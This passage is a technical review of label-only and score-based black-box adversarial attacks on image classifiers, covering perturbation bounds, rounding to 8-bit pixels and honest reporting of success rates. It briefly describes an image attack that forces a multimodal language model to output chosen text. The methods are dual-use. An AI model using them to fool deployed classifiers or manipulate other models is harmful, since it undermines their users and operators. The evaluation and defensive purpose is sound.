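The last direction is the best possible, because the smallest L-infinity distance to the boundary is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.20 / 5 = 0.04. RayS used two binary searches and four single queries that found no better direction.

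RayS also succeeds on the two-pixel model where the partial-information attack stalled at 0.08. In that model, raising the first value by 0.08 or lowering the second by 0.04 changes the label. Starting from (+, +), RayS finds the boundary at 0.08. Flipping the second sign gives (0.08, −0.08), which passes the quick check, and binary search then reduces the distance to 0.04. A sign flip moves a pixel to the other side of its clean value in one step, whereas a shrinking box only reduces the changes already there.

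A comparison with Sign-OPT, an earlier label-only attack, gives some evidence that the restriction to signs matters. Sign-OPT also searches for the direction with the nearest boundary, but its directions can have entries of any size, it measures L2 distance, and it has to estimate a gradient. Chen and Gu gave both attacks up to 10,000 queries per image on ResNet-50. Sign-OPT met the bound of 0.05 on 36.0% of images and RayS on 99.8%. The attacks differ in several ways, so the restriction may not account for the whole gap.

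RayS can miss an adversarial example inside the box. Chen and Gu prove that, given enough queries, the version that flips one sign at a time ends at a direction that no single flip can improve, but flipping two distant signs together might still improve it. The quick check can also reject a good direction if the ray crosses the decision boundary more than once. For example, if the best distance so far is 0.06 and a new direction gives a wrong label between 0.03 and 0.05 but the correct one at 0.06, RayS drops it after one query. RayS also never tests an image in which some pixel values change by much less than others, except when those values are near black or white.

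### What ADBA and DPAttack change

ADBA removes most of the binary searches. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two new directions, then queries both at the same distance. If only one gives a wrong label, that direction has the nearer boundary, so ADBA keeps it without measuring the exact distance to the boundary.

Suppose the best distance so far is 0.08 and both new directions give a wrong label there. ADBA tests 0.04, where both labels are correct, and then 0.06, where only the second direction gives a wrong label. The second direction becomes the best, with a recorded distance of 0.06. *ADBA* reports that telling two directions apart takes four queries on average in the version that picks its test distances from the typical spread of boundary distances.

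The saving can cause ADBA to miss a success within a hard bound. In this example, the true boundary lies between 0.04 and 0.06. If it is at 0.045 and the queries run out, ADBA reports a distance of 0.06 and a failure, although the image at 0.05 in the same direction is misclassified. One more query at exactly ε would detect this.

DPAttack still makes comparisons in pairs, but it starts from a better pattern and divides the image differently. It measures how much each spatial frequency varies between small blocks of the clean image, draws random noise with the same variation, and keeps only the signs of that noise. It also tries a pattern of coloured squares inspired by Square Attack, then starts from whichever of the two patterns has the nearer boundary.

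The starting pattern contains many stretches of neighbouring values with the same sign, and DPAttack flips whole stretches instead of blocks of equal size. An equal-sized block may cut across several stretches, only some of which need flipping, so the effects of flipping it partly cancel. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values but only about 6,000 to 20,000 stretches, depending on the settings.

The two changes help only when used together. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, with 500 queries per image, Liu and colleagues got a success rate of 50.5% with the new start and the new blocks, but only 37.0% with the new start and ADBA's equal blocks. When every sign started at +1, both kinds of block achieved 45.0%.

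The printed pseudocode for RayS and for ADBA contains errors that can make failed attacks look successful. In RayS's binary search, if the model labels the midpoint correctly, the boundary is further out, but the printed version moves the outer limit inwards. The search then converges to a distance near zero, where the model still classifies the input correctly.

ADBA's pseudocode picks the wrong midpoint after both directions fail. In the example above, after trying 0.04, it would try 0.02 instead of 0.06, climb back to about 0.04, and return that distance, even though neither direction changes the label there. With ε = 0.05, the attack would stop and count the image as a success. The written descriptions of both methods are correct, and a final query on the returned image would reveal either error.

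### How Square Attack stays inside the box

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses a much simpler search. It adds a random square to the image, keeps it if the loss falls, and then tries another. The loss is the true class's score minus the highest other score, so it drops below zero when the label changes.

1. **Start with stripes.** Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, each colour channel goes up or down by ε at random.
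2. **Choose a square.** Take the side length from a fixed schedule and the position at random.
3. **Choose its colour.** For each colour channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to every value in the square.
4. **Project.** Clip the result to the box and to the valid pixel range.
5. **Query.** Keep the new image if the loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise go back to the previous one. Stop as soon as the label changes or the queries run out.

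The step of 2ε takes a pixel value from one edge of its interval to the other, because the box extends ε in each direction. With ε = 0.05, a pixel that was originally 0.5 always has a perturbed value of 0.45 or 0.55. Adding 0.10 to 0.45 gives 0.55, the upper edge. Adding 0.10 to 0.55 gives 0.65, which clipping returns to 0.55.

Because the attack clips before it queries, the loss always belongs to an image that meets the bound.

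On a 224 × 224 image with 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels on a side to 3. Squares suit convolutional networks, which apply small square filters to an image. A 6 × 6 square contains sixteen complete 3 × 3 windows, while a 3 × 12 rectangle of the same area contains only ten. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. The stripes also help. On VGG-16, another convolutional network, the median successful attack took one query, so at least half of the successes needed only the stripes.

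SignHunter and Parsimonious Attack, two slightly earlier score-based methods, also search the corners of the box. They divide the image into a coarse grid, set whole blocks to +ε or −ε, and then refine the grid, much as RayS does using only labels. The SignHunter paper presents this as a way to estimate the signs of the gradient. Square Attack, by contrast, can put its squares anywhere in the image.

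At a bound of 0.05 and with up to 10,000 queries on Inception-v3, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images, SignHunter on 1.0% and Parsimonious Attack on 1.5%. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries with Square Attack, 471 with SignHunter and 722 with Parsimonious Attack.

### Opposite failures

RayS nearly always finds a misclassified image, but the attack fails if that image is outside the L-infinity box. Square Attack always keeps its image inside the box, so it fails when the model still classifies that image correctly.

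If the threshold in the four-pixel example rises from 0.20 to 0.30, changing the label takes a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of at least 0.06, so no perturbation within a bound of 0.05 can change it. RayS ends at (0.06, 0.06, −0.06, 0.06), which the model misclassifies. A search that stays in the box, as Square Attack does, can raise the sum only to 0.25, at (0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05), where the label is still correct.

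Clipping the RayS result gives exactly the second image, because every value has changed by the same amount and clipping is therefore the same as scaling down the perturbation. Neither can turn a RayS failure into a success unless the ray crosses the boundary again.

A failed RayS run gives a distance, here 0.06, whereas a failed Square Attack run gives a final loss, which shows how close the scores came to changing the label but not how much larger ε would have to be. Square Attack's misclassification rate and in-bound success rate are always equal.

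An attack that stays in the box can still miss adversarial examples there. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two MNIST defences, Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing, at a bound of 0.3. The defended models kept 62.1% and 65.7% accuracy under SignHunter, but only 6.1% and 2.6% under Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries per image. SignHunter therefore missed an adversarial example in the box for more than half of the images, although it searches the corners as Square Attack does.

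### Adversarially trained models

On ordinary networks, RayS and Square Attack succeed so often that their failures hardly matter. Adversarially trained networks are a harder test. Liu and colleagues attacked two of them in 2026, with 200 images and at most 1,000 queries per image:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| TtBA | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| RayS | 20.5% | 44.5% |
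| ADBA | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| DPAttack, block size chosen for each image | 21.0% | 48.5% |
| DPAttack, best fixed block size | 22.5% | 50.5% |

The table in their paper does not list the bounds, but the ImageNet figures for ADBA and DPAttack match those in an appendix for ε = 0.05, so the ImageNet bound was 0.05. The network was trained with a smaller bound, 8/255 (about 0.031), so an attack at 0.05 can change each pixel value by about 60% more than the training prepared the network for. The 44.5% is therefore not a success rate at the bound the defence was built for. The CIFAR-10 bound was probably also 0.05, since the tests on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks used it, but the figures don't confirm this.

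Uncertainty about the bound does not affect comparisons between attacks on the same network. RayS succeeded more than four times as often as HopSkipJump on both networks, which suggests that much of HopSkipJump's failure comes from its method. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump succeeded on 21 images and the better version of DPAttack on 101. If the attacks used the same images, HopSkipJump missed an adversarial example in the box for at least 80 of them, and RayS for at least 12. It remains unknown whether the 99 images on which DPAttack failed have adversarial examples in the box.

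The differences among RayS, ADBA and DPAttack are less certain. On CIFAR-10, RayS and ADBA differ by one image. DPAttack's best result also uses the block size with the highest average success across query budgets, and an attacker would not know that block size in advance.

A thousand queries is also a small budget for attacking a robust model. Chen and Gu tested RayS on five defended CIFAR-10 networks and found that its results levelled off only after about 10,000 queries. They allowed up to 40,000 queries at a bound of 0.031 and measured the accuracy each network kept, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last column gives the best result from the white-box attacks they ran.

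| Defence | HopSkipJump | RayS | SignHunter | Square Attack | Best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 76.8% | 54.0% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| TRADES | 71.6% | 57.3% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 66.6% | 42.5% | 61.9% | 58.2% | 57.9% |
| Feature scattering | 70.0% | 44.5% | 67.3% | 55.3% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 70.5% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 69.0% | 68.9% |

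On the first two networks, the bounded attacks did slightly better than RayS, as one might expect, since they also see the scores. On the other three, RayS did much better than all of them, including the white-box attacks. On the network trained with adversarial interpolation, RayS lowered accuracy by 22 points more than Square Attack did, so Square Attack missed an adversarial example within the bound on at least 22% of the images.

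Chen and Gu attribute this to the loss. Suppose two images both give the true class a probability of 0.5. In one, a single wrong class has a probability of 0.49, and in the other, fifty wrong classes share the remaining 0.5. The first is much closer to a wrong label, but cross-entropy, a common loss that depends only on the true class's probability, has the same value for both. Square Attack's loss handles this case, but it can also be a poor predictor of which image will lead to a misclassification. RayS compares distances to the decision boundary and needs no loss.

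The results fit this explanation. Against feature scattering, SignHunter left 67.3% accuracy and the stronger of the two cross-entropy white-box runs left 70.4%. Square Attack and the best white-box attack, which both use the other loss, left 55.3% and 54.8%. A defence that makes the scores misleading can therefore look robust to every bounded attack that relies on them.

RayS's average distance to the boundary on the first network was 0.038, outside the bound of 0.031. But the average doesn't show how often the attack met the bound. RayS lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 54.0%, so it met the bound on roughly 38% of the images the network had classified correctly.

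### Changing the bound

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the bound. Zheng and colleagues ran score-based attacks at bounds from 1/255 to 32/255. Over that range, Parsimonious Attack's success rate rose from 27% to 100% and Square Attack's from 31% to 100%. At 1/255, no attack they tested exceeded 31%, even with help from a substitute model. At 32/255, every attack reached 100% except NES, the gradient-estimating method of Ilyas and colleagues, which reached 79%. The success rate at 32/255 therefore doesn't distinguish most of the attacks.

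The bound matters just as much on the adversarially trained ImageNet network, as Liu and colleagues found when they varied it with the label-only attacks:

| Bound | ADBA | DPAttack, best fixed block size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| 0.05 | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.08 | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| 0.10 | 85.5% | 87.0% |

Raising the bound from 0.03, just under the one used in training, to 0.05 increased ADBA's success rate by 19 points. At any one bound, success rates differed between attacks by at most 5.5 points.

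Zheng and colleagues left label-only attacks out of their sweep, arguing that a bound doesn't apply to a method that starts from a misclassified image and works inwards. But Croce and Hein noted that one run of their minimum-distance method can give results for every bound, and the same is true of a label-only attack of this kind if it keeps going after it first meets a bound. ADBA and DPAttack normally stop as soon as the distance is within ε, so a run at ε = 0.10 that ends at a distance of 0.09 doesn't show whether the same search would have reached 0.05.

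## Rounding to whole pixel values

With a bound of 0.05, Square Attack changes most pixel values by exactly 0.05, which is 12.75 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. An ordinary image file can't store that change because it holds only whole numbers. Attack programs usually search over real numbers and pass them straight to the model, so the problem appears only when someone saves the result. Rounding, which Carlini and Wagner called discretization, can then push a pixel value past the bound or make the model classify the image correctly again.

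Whether pixel values must be rounded also depends on the file format. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists JPEG, PNG and BMP as formats that store whole numbers, while TIFF and OpenEXR can store real numbers but are rarely used in AI. JPEG's lossy compression changes pixel values further. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly.

### The bound in pixel levels

One step on the 0-to-255 scale, here called a level, equals 1/255, or about 0.0039. The clean image already has whole values, so any stored change is a whole number of levels. The largest change that meets the bound is

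m = ⌊255 · ε⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Bound as printed | In levels | Largest stored change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 7 |
| 0.031 | 7.905 | 7 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 76 |

Papers often treat 0.031 and 8/255 as the same bound, but 8/255 is about 0.0314, so an attack run at 8/255 violates a bound of 0.031. The two bounds differ by only about 1%, but once images are saved with whole pixel values, 8/255 allows a change of 8 levels and 0.031 allows only 7.

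If the bound is a whole number of pixel levels (a multiple of 1/255), rounding to the nearest level can't break it, because both ends of every pixel's allowed interval are whole numbers. This holds for 4/255 and 8/255, which *Keep It Real* (2025) gives as the usual bounds for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It doesn't hold for a bound of 0.05, because a change of 12.75 levels rounds to 13, which is about 0.051.

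Rounding down to 12 levels meets the bound, but the model may no longer misclassify the image. In the four-pixel model, if every clean value is 128 and the label changes when the four changes add up to 0.195, or 49.7 levels, four changes of 12 levels add up to only 48 and the label stays the same.

| Change to each value | Sum in levels | Within 0.05 | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.75, before saving | 51 | yes | yes |
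| 13, rounded to the nearest level | 52 | no | yes |
| 12, rounded towards the clean image | 48 | yes | no |

The L-infinity box contains an adversarial example with real-valued pixels, but none with the whole pixel values that an 8-bit file requires. Whether the attack counts as a success depends on whether the attacker has to submit an image file. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) argue in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* that even an attacker who knows a social network's classifier in full must upload a file that the platform can read.

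### How many results survived in 2019

In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), Bu, Duan and colleagues analysed 35 published methods and judged that discretization affected 29 of them. They then ran 20 open-source tools and converted the resulting images to whole pixel values. For 14 of the tools, some images were no longer adversarial after conversion, and eight of those tools lost more than half. The Boundary Attack succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images before conversion and on 28 afterwards.

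In a second test, Bu and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 100 images with an L-infinity bound of 10 levels. NES-PGD is the full-score attack of Ilyas and colleagues, and Bandits is a later score-based attack that also estimates gradients. DFA is Bu and colleagues' own method.

| Attack | Any wrong label: before → after conversion | Chosen wrong label: before → after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 89% → 5% | 69% → 5% |
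| AutoZOOM | 100% → 57% | 95% → 43% |
| NES-PGD | 100% → 77% | 100% → 47% |
| Bandits | 100% → 12% | not tested |
| GenAttack | 100% → 93% | 100% → 84% |
| DFA | 99% → 99% | 96% → 96% |

ZOO and AutoZOOM ran under a looser L2 limit instead of the L-infinity bound, so their figures are not in-bound success rates.

ZOO's heavy loss makes sense because its perturbations were small. The mean squared error that Bu and colleagues report for its untargeted attack corresponds to a typical change of about one level, and rounding can alter each value by up to half a level. Bandits' loss is harder to explain, because its typical change was about 9.5 levels. Bu and colleagues used each tool's own conversion routine, so some of the losses may come from that code.

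These figures are for attack code from 2019 or earlier, tested on an undefended network, so they are a poor guide to how much a current attack would lose from rounding.

### Searching over whole numbers

DFA avoids the problem by never leaving the whole numbers. Every candidate changes each pixel value by a whole number of levels between −10 and 10, clipped to the range from 0 to 255. In the ImageNet tests, the search ran as follows:

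1. Draw five random perturbations and query the model with each resulting image. For an untargeted attack, score an image by 1 minus the second-highest class probability, or 0 if the label has changed.
2. Separate the two perturbations with the lowest scores from the other three.
3. Copy one of the two good perturbations and pick ten of its entries at random. For each entry, narrow the permitted range to move away from the values in the poor perturbations, then draw a new whole number from that range.
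4. Make three such copies, query them, and keep the best five perturbations seen so far. Repeat until the label changes or the iterations run out.

Suppose the good perturbation changes a pixel value by +3, and the three poor ones change it by +8, +6 and −2. Most of the poor values are higher than +3, so the upper limit drops from 10 to a random whole number between 3 and 6. The attack then picks the new change from between −10 and that limit.

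In the untargeted test, DFA averaged 4,746 queries per image and NES-PGD, a comparable search, averaged 4,741. Keeping pixel values whole throughout the search therefore didn't require noticeably more queries.

An attacker who can only upload ordinary image files has to search over whole pixel values, because those files store nothing finer. ZOO's gradient estimate raises a pixel value by 0.0001, or 0.026 levels, and rounding would erase that change. NES-PGD adds noise with a typical size of 0.001, or about a quarter of a level. If that noise is normally distributed and the starting image has whole pixel values, about 95% of the noise values would round to zero. Both attacks would need larger test changes to work with such files.

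### Why results on the boundary are most exposed

Because the clean values are whole, rounding the image is the same as rounding the perturbation. Bonnet and colleagues point out that any change smaller than half a level rounds to zero, while a change between half a level and one level rounds up to a full level. If an attack changes every value by 0.4 levels, the saved image is therefore identical to the clean one.

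Even a large perturbation can fail if it ends on the decision boundary, as HopSkipJump's does, because it has no margin to absorb the rounding error. Bu and colleagues found this with the white-box attack BIM. The original code used steps of whole pixel levels, and all of its adversarial images still worked after rounding. The version in Foolbox, an attack library, adds a binary search between the adversarial image and the clean one to find the boundary, and 90% of its adversarial images failed after rounding. Bu and colleagues attribute the failures to the binary search, though the two programs may differ in other ways.

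Bonnet and colleagues give an example with much larger changes. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, looking for the smallest distortion that changed each label. For a photo of a street sign, the rounded perturbation had a root-mean-square size of 7.16 levels, but the network again classified the photo as "street sign". When they used the gradient to choose whether to round each value up or down, the perturbation was slightly smaller, at 6.91 levels, and the network classified the photo as "doormat".

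If an adversarial image stops fooling a model once its pixels are rounded for saving, that is weak evidence that the model is robust. On ResNet-18, plain rounding greatly reduced the success rates of the four attacks that Bonnet and colleagues tested at small distortions, while their gradient-guided rounding nearly preserved the original rates. Plain rounding had therefore missed nearby adversarial images with whole pixel values.

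### Newer evidence

The same effect still occurs in recent attacks. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) optimises an image so that a language model that accepts pictures produces a chosen text. It reports that saving the image as 8-bit whole numbers and reloading it could disrupt the attack. To counter this, the method adds random noise at every step, matched in size to the rounding error, so that the search favours images that would survive rounding.

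Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, tested whether rounding during the search helps find 8-bit images that one model labels differently depending on which mathematics library runs it. On CIFAR-10, with libraries running on CPUs, computing each gradient at the rounded image produced about 2.2 times as many such images as rounding only to check for success. When a GPU was involved, it produced 1% to 2% fewer. Their goal differs from an ordinary attack's, but the CPU result resembles Shirian and colleagues' result for clipping.

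### Checking the stored image

An evaluator can enforce the bound on the saved file in four steps:

1. Before the attack, convert the bound to m levels and run the search with a bound of m/255. For ε = 0.05, that is 12/255.
2. Afterwards, round every pixel value towards its clean value and save the image in a lossless format.
3. Reload the file, subtract the clean image, and check that the largest absolute difference is at most m.
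4. Query the model with the reloaded file. Count a success only if the label is still wrong.

If uᵢ is the change to a pixel value in levels, the rounding in line 2 is

stored changeᵢ = sign(uᵢ) · ⌊|uᵢ|⌋.

Rounding towards the clean image can never increase the L-infinity norm, but it can bring back the correct label. If every change is smaller than one level, it restores the clean image completely. In the four-pixel model with a threshold of 0.15, or 38.25 levels, the L-infinity version of HopSkipJump stops at 9.56 levels per value. Rounding reduces each of the four changes to 9, for a total of 36, so the attack fails. Four changes of 10 would succeed and stay within the limit of 12.

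A repair is therefore worth trying before recording a failure. Rounding to the nearest level and clipping to m takes the fewest queries, just one more. Carlini and Wagner instead search greedily from the rounded image, changing one pixel value at a time. In Bu and colleagues' MNIST tests, this search raised the post-conversion success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack from 88% to 100% for untargeted attacks and from 75% to 100% for targeted ones. The search relies on gradients, so a black-box attacker would have to replace them with queries. Any repaired image has to pass lines 3 and 4 again.

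**Floating-point tolerance.** Computers store most real numbers only approximately, so a direct comparison with ε can reject an image that meets the bound. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.05 to 0.5 and then subtracting 0.5 gives about 0.05000001. A tolerance of 0.000001 fixes this and is almost 4,000 times smaller than one pixel level. A tolerance of 0.001 is too loose because it would accept a change of 8/255 (about 0.0314) under a bound of 0.031. Comparing whole numbers from the saved files needs no tolerance, but the program must first convert them to signed integers, because 3 − 5 gives 254 in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic.

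Small arithmetic differences can also change the label. Möller and colleagues explain that mathematics libraries add numbers in different orders and round the intermediate results, so their totals differ slightly. The researchers searched for CIFAR-10 images that get different labels from a GPU library and a CPU library, and succeeded on about 95% of attempts. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which only aims to end near the decision boundary, produced such a conflict on at most 1.76% of images. That risk is much smaller than the risk from rounding to whole pixel values.

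For ordinary inputs the risk is even smaller. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that none of 34 strict 32-bit conversions of trained models changed a decision. A default setting that allowed a less precise number format changed 9 of 7,854 decisions by one image classifier. Conversion to 8-bit arithmetic had a larger effect. Two 8-bit versions of the same ResNet-50, calibrated on different images, disagreed on 3.44% of inputs. The final query should therefore go to the exact version of the model under evaluation, on the same hardware and with the same settings.

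### Measure before resizing and normalisation

Classifiers usually rescale pixel values before the network receives them. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) reports ranges of 0 to 1, −1 to 1 and −3 to 3, with scaling that sometimes differs between colour channels. A change of 0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1 is 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 6.4 levels. Some networks only subtract an average from the 0-to-255 values, so a change of 0.05 is a twentieth of one level. Measuring the change on the stored file avoids these conversions.

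Resizing can hide a violation. If an attack changes one pixel value by 20 levels and leaves its neighbour unchanged, averaging the two gives a change of 10. A check after resizing would accept the image under a limit of 12, although the file exceeds that limit.

The final query must include resizing, cropping and normalisation, because the deployed model applies them. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier evaluations often skipped some of these steps, and that attacks performed worse when all of them were applied.

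Some models also round their inputs as a defence, and an attack failure caused by that rounding does count towards the model's robustness. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) shows that if every clean input value is exactly 0 or 1, rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5. This guarantee doesn't extend to photographs rounded to a few levels, because a tiny change can push a clean value across a nearby rounding threshold. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), rounding to three levels left a classifier with 85.85% accuracy on clean images and 80.08% under a gradient-based attack. Spreading each rounding error over neighbouring pixels raised these figures to 91.74% and 87.81%.

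## How to report an attack that finds nothing within the bound

After checking the saved files, an evaluator may find that an attack fooled the model on nearly every image but never within the bound. That run could be reported as "98% success" if the bound is ignored or "0% success" if it is applied. Carlini and colleagues accept either the distances between the original and adversarial images or a success rate at a stated threshold. An evaluator can report both, because the success rate at any threshold can be calculated from the list of distances.

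### One run, every bound

Suppose a minimum-distance attack on five images finds misclassified versions of four, at L-infinity distances of 6, 10, 14 and 40 pixel levels, and none for the fifth. The in-bound success rate is 0% for any bound below 6/255, 20% from 6/255, 40% from 10/255, 60% from 14/255 and 80% from 40/255. Carlini and colleagues call the curve of success rate against the bound the most useful plot for an unbounded attack. For a single number, they suggest the mean or median distance. The median is better when the attack fails on some images, because a mean has to leave them out. Counting the fifth image as further away than all the others gives a median of 14/255.

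To produce the whole curve, the attack must continue past the first bound it meets, and its distances must be L-infinity distances. If the attack minimises the L2 norm, its last image may not have the smallest L-infinity distance, so the program should record the smallest L-infinity distance among all the misclassified images it queried.

Bounded attacks need a new run for each bound, so Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over the bound for each image. Finding the smallest successful bound between 1/255 and 64/255 then takes about six runs per image instead of 64.

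The curve can also reveal a faulty attack. The success rate should never fall as the bound grows, because an image that meets a small bound also meets a larger one. At a bound of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing. With ten equally common classes, an attack that leaves accuracy well above 10% at that bound isn't working properly.

Scionis and colleagues plot the same curve inverted, as the share of images that the model still classifies correctly at each bound. They used AutoAttack to recompute the ranking of published defences at ten bounds. Under the L2 norm, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under the L-infinity norm, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. However, they found only one pair of defences that changed order under L-infinity at bounds larger than the standard one, so the evidence that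 larger bounds change the comparison is weaker for that norm.

Their curves also show that an evaluator can sometimes reject a model without finishing the test. More queries can only shorten the distances an attack finds, so they can only make a model look weaker. After 4,000 queries per image, one CIFAR-10 defence already looked weaker at every bound than another did after 12,000, so they could reject it at that point. An evaluator can't accept a model early, because one that looks strong after 4,000 queries may look weak after 12,000.

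### What papers count as a success

An in-bound success needs both a wrong label and a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of at most ε, but papers often print only the first condition. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* gives a formula that counts an image as a success whenever its final label is wrong. The paper's algorithm searches until the distance is at most ε or the queries run out, and it returns an image in either case. The formula would therefore count a misclassified image as a success even if it was outside the bound. The reported rates follow the paper's text, in which Liu and colleagues count an attack as failed if it finds no valid example within the query budget. Using the formula as printed would give much higher rates.

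In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues leave label-only attacks out of their plot of success against the bound, which they consider "no longer applicable" to such attacks. For these attacks, they instead plot the mean squared error between the altered and clean images, with success held at 100%.

Reporting mean squared error follows the advice to report distance, but it is the wrong distance for an L-infinity bound. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing ten pixel values by 0.5 each gives a mean squared error of about 0.000017. Changing every value by 0.03 gives 0.0009, about 54 times as much, yet only the second image meets a bound of 0.03.

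Elsewhere in the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues do give success rates for label-only attacks. They define success by the label alone, but also state that an L-infinity bound of 0.03 applied to all attacks. They appear to have enforced the bound, because two label-only attacks, OPT and Sign-OPT, often failed on every image against defended models. Such attacks start from a misclassified image, so they should rarely fail if only the label counts.

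Other papers state the limit next to the results. The attack in Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, minimises L2 distance until the queries run out, and its algorithm includes no limit. The heading of the paper's CIFAR-10 results table gives the query budgets and a limit of 0.10 on a measure called ρ. This is the second of Carlini and colleagues' options, a threshold applied after the search.

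When a paper compares attacks, all of them need the same limits. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that some papers compared a new attack with older ones that had less information. When they gave one older attack local substitute models, the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

A looser distance limit can create the same kind of false advantage. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) targets systems that predict where nearby vehicles will go. The method is modelled on the Boundary Attack and sets no fixed limit on how far the input trajectory may move. It made the systems misread a vehicle's intended manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of cases, with perturbations below 0.45 metres, and Li, Yan and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed existing black-box methods.

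The paper describes the rival score-based attacks as searching inside a norm ball, but that general description doesn't establish what limits the baselines had in the experiments. If their limit was smaller than the new attack's, part of the new attack's advantage could come from the difference. A fair comparison would give every method the same limit, such as 0.45 metres, and count anything beyond it as a failure.

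### A report on 200 images

Suppose an evaluator draws 220 CIFAR-10 images at random, and the model classifies 200 of them correctly. An invented label-only attack then runs on those 200. It ends with a misclassified version of 196, none of them within the bound of 8/255. A report could contain the following:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 200 of 220 (90.9%) |
| Attacker's access | predicted label only |
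| Query budget | 5,000 per image, used in full on all 200 |
| Misclassification rate, any distance | 196 of 200 (98%) |
| In-bound success rate at 8/255 | 0 of 200 (0%), approximate 95% upper limit 1.5% |
| L-infinity distance | smallest 10/255, median 31/255, none for 4 images |
| Success rate at larger bounds | 3% at 12/255, 11% at 16/255, 52% at 32/255, 89% at 64/255 |

Both rates use the 200 images the attack ran on as their denominator. This excludes the 20 images the model already misclassified, since they would count as successes with no change to the image. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the clean image must be classified correctly, so the report should state which rule it uses.

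The four images for which the attack found no misclassified version need an explanation, because Carlini and colleagues treat a success rate below 100% for an unbounded attack as a sign of incorrect use. The attack's random starting noise may never have changed the label of these images. Starting from a photograph of another class would fix that.

The upper limit of 1.5% comes from asking how high the attack's true in-bound rate could be without making 200 failures in a row very unlikely. If the rate is p, the probability of 200 failures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

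p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149, or about 1.5%.

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of images. With no successes, it is about 0.3% for 1,000 images and about 14% for 20. The calculation assumes that the images are a random sample and that later runs use the same attack, settings and query budget.

The limit applies to this attack's success rate, not to the share of images that have an adversarial example within the bound. That share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because an attack that always stops outside the bound would fail on all 200 images regardless. Testing more images would lower the limit but show nothing more about the model, because the attack would fail for the same reason on each one.

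Reporting the result as robust accuracy, the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, could be misleading. With no success inside the box, robust accuracy at 8/255 would equal clean accuracy, 90.9%. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues tested, the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack at that bound was 67.8%. The 23-point gap would more likely reflect a weak attack than a record level of robustness.

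Zheng and colleagues make this mistake in a caption. They measure how hard a model is to attack by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate, so the result is infinite when the success rate is zero. They write that an infinite result implies "an extremely hard attacked model", but it could just as well mean that the attack doesn't work.

### Query averages over successes only

Papers usually report the average number of queries alongside the success rate. Liu et al. and Zheng et al. both average over successful attacks only, which makes weak attacks look efficient. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest images needs few queries for them, and the average leaves out the images on which it uses up its query budget.

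The first two columns of figures below come from Liu and colleagues' test on ResNet-50, with a bound of 0.05 and up to 5,000 queries per image. The last two also count the failed runs, assuming each used all 5,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images | Queries spent per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce, random start | 19.0% | 140 | 4,077 | about 21,500 |
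| HopSkipJump | 21.0% | 210 | 3,994 | about 19,000 |
| TtBA | 67.5% | 1,441 | 2,598 | about 3,850 |
| RayS | 100% | 522 | 522 | 522 |
| ADBA | 100% | 249 | 249 | 249 |

The usual average, which covers only successful runs, makes Bounce the most efficient attack in the table and TtBA the least. If we also count the queries from failed runs, Bounce uses more than five times as many queries per success as TtBA and about 86 times as many as ADBA.

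The usual average query count leaves out failed attacks, so it can also rise as an attack finds more adversarial examples. When Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 1,000 to 5,000 queries, TtBA's success rate rose from 32.5% to 67.5%, and its average rose from 414 queries to 1,441 because the extra successes were on harder images. Liu and colleagues' own attack sometimes has a higher average than a version of Bounce, which they also attribute to its successes on hard images.

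Dividing the average by the success rate, as Zheng and colleagues do, only partly fixes the problem. Bounce scores 737 and TtBA 2,135, so Bounce still looks almost three times as efficient.

Reporting success rates at several query budgets avoids the distortion because every image stays in the denominator. An evaluator can also take the median query count over all images, counting each failure as above the budget, which would make Bounce's median "more than 5,000". The 200-image report has no successes to average over, so it should give the total, which is a million queries without an adversarial example within the bound.

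### Running a bounded attack on the same images

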